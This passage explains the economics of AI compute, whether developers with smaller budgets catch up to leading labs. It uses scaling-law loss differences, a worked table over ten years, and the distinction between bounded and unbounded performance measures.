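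Savings that everyone adopts don't close the gap with the leaders. With equal labor, a developer with ten times the compute of its rival advances 2.8 times as fast, both before and after the saving. The gap widens if a leader keeps a method secret. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and that having less compute makes experiments harder to run.

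Followers can also save money by skipping experiments that leaders have already run. A developer that avoided half of the work outside final runs would need 45% less money, based on OpenAI's 2024 figures. There is little direct evidence that this happens, since only one of the two followers that Denain and Wu studied divided its spending as the theory predicts. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which cheaper open models matched expensive proprietary ones after a delay that was often less than a year. These results are consistent with copying, but they don't show how many experiments the followers skipped.

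Some researchers who study the economics of computing, including several of Fogelson's coauthors, have argued that developers with small fixed budgets will eventually catch up because returns to scale diminish. Both kinds of developer benefit from better chips and algorithms, and the leader also spends more each year. The difference in loss between them is

difference = A × C_small^(−α) − A × C_leader^(−α)

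where C is compute adjusted for better algorithms and A and α are constants. Both terms shrink toward zero, so the difference rises for a while and then falls.

Suppose both developers start with a model like Chinchilla, whose loss is 0.156 above the minimum possible. Shared improvements make each dollar four times as effective each year, and the leader also multiplies its spending by 2.4 each year. If halving the loss above the minimum takes 49 times the compute, as in the formula fitted to Chinchilla's pilot runs, then α is about 0.18.

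| Years | Leader's spending relative to the small developer's | Difference in loss | Small developer's loss above the minimum, relative to the leader's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 times | 0.018 | 1.2 times |
| 3 | 14 times | 0.028 | 1.6 times |
| 10 | 6,300 times | 0.010 | 4.8 times |

The difference peaks after about three years, at roughly the predicted difference between Gopher and Chinchilla. After ten years, it has fallen by almost two-thirds, even though the leader is spending thousands of times as much as the small developer. If the gains from better algorithms grow with scale, the small developer would improve more slowly and catch up later.

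The last column shows why Fogelson and colleagues doubt that the small developer catches up on every measure. They prove that the gap eventually disappears on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers. On a measure without a limit, it disappears only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Their example is two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants it to be correct. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a cheap model eventually does almost as well as an expensive one. The other wants the agent to complete the longest possible task with an acceptable error rate, and still benefits from the leader's larger budget.
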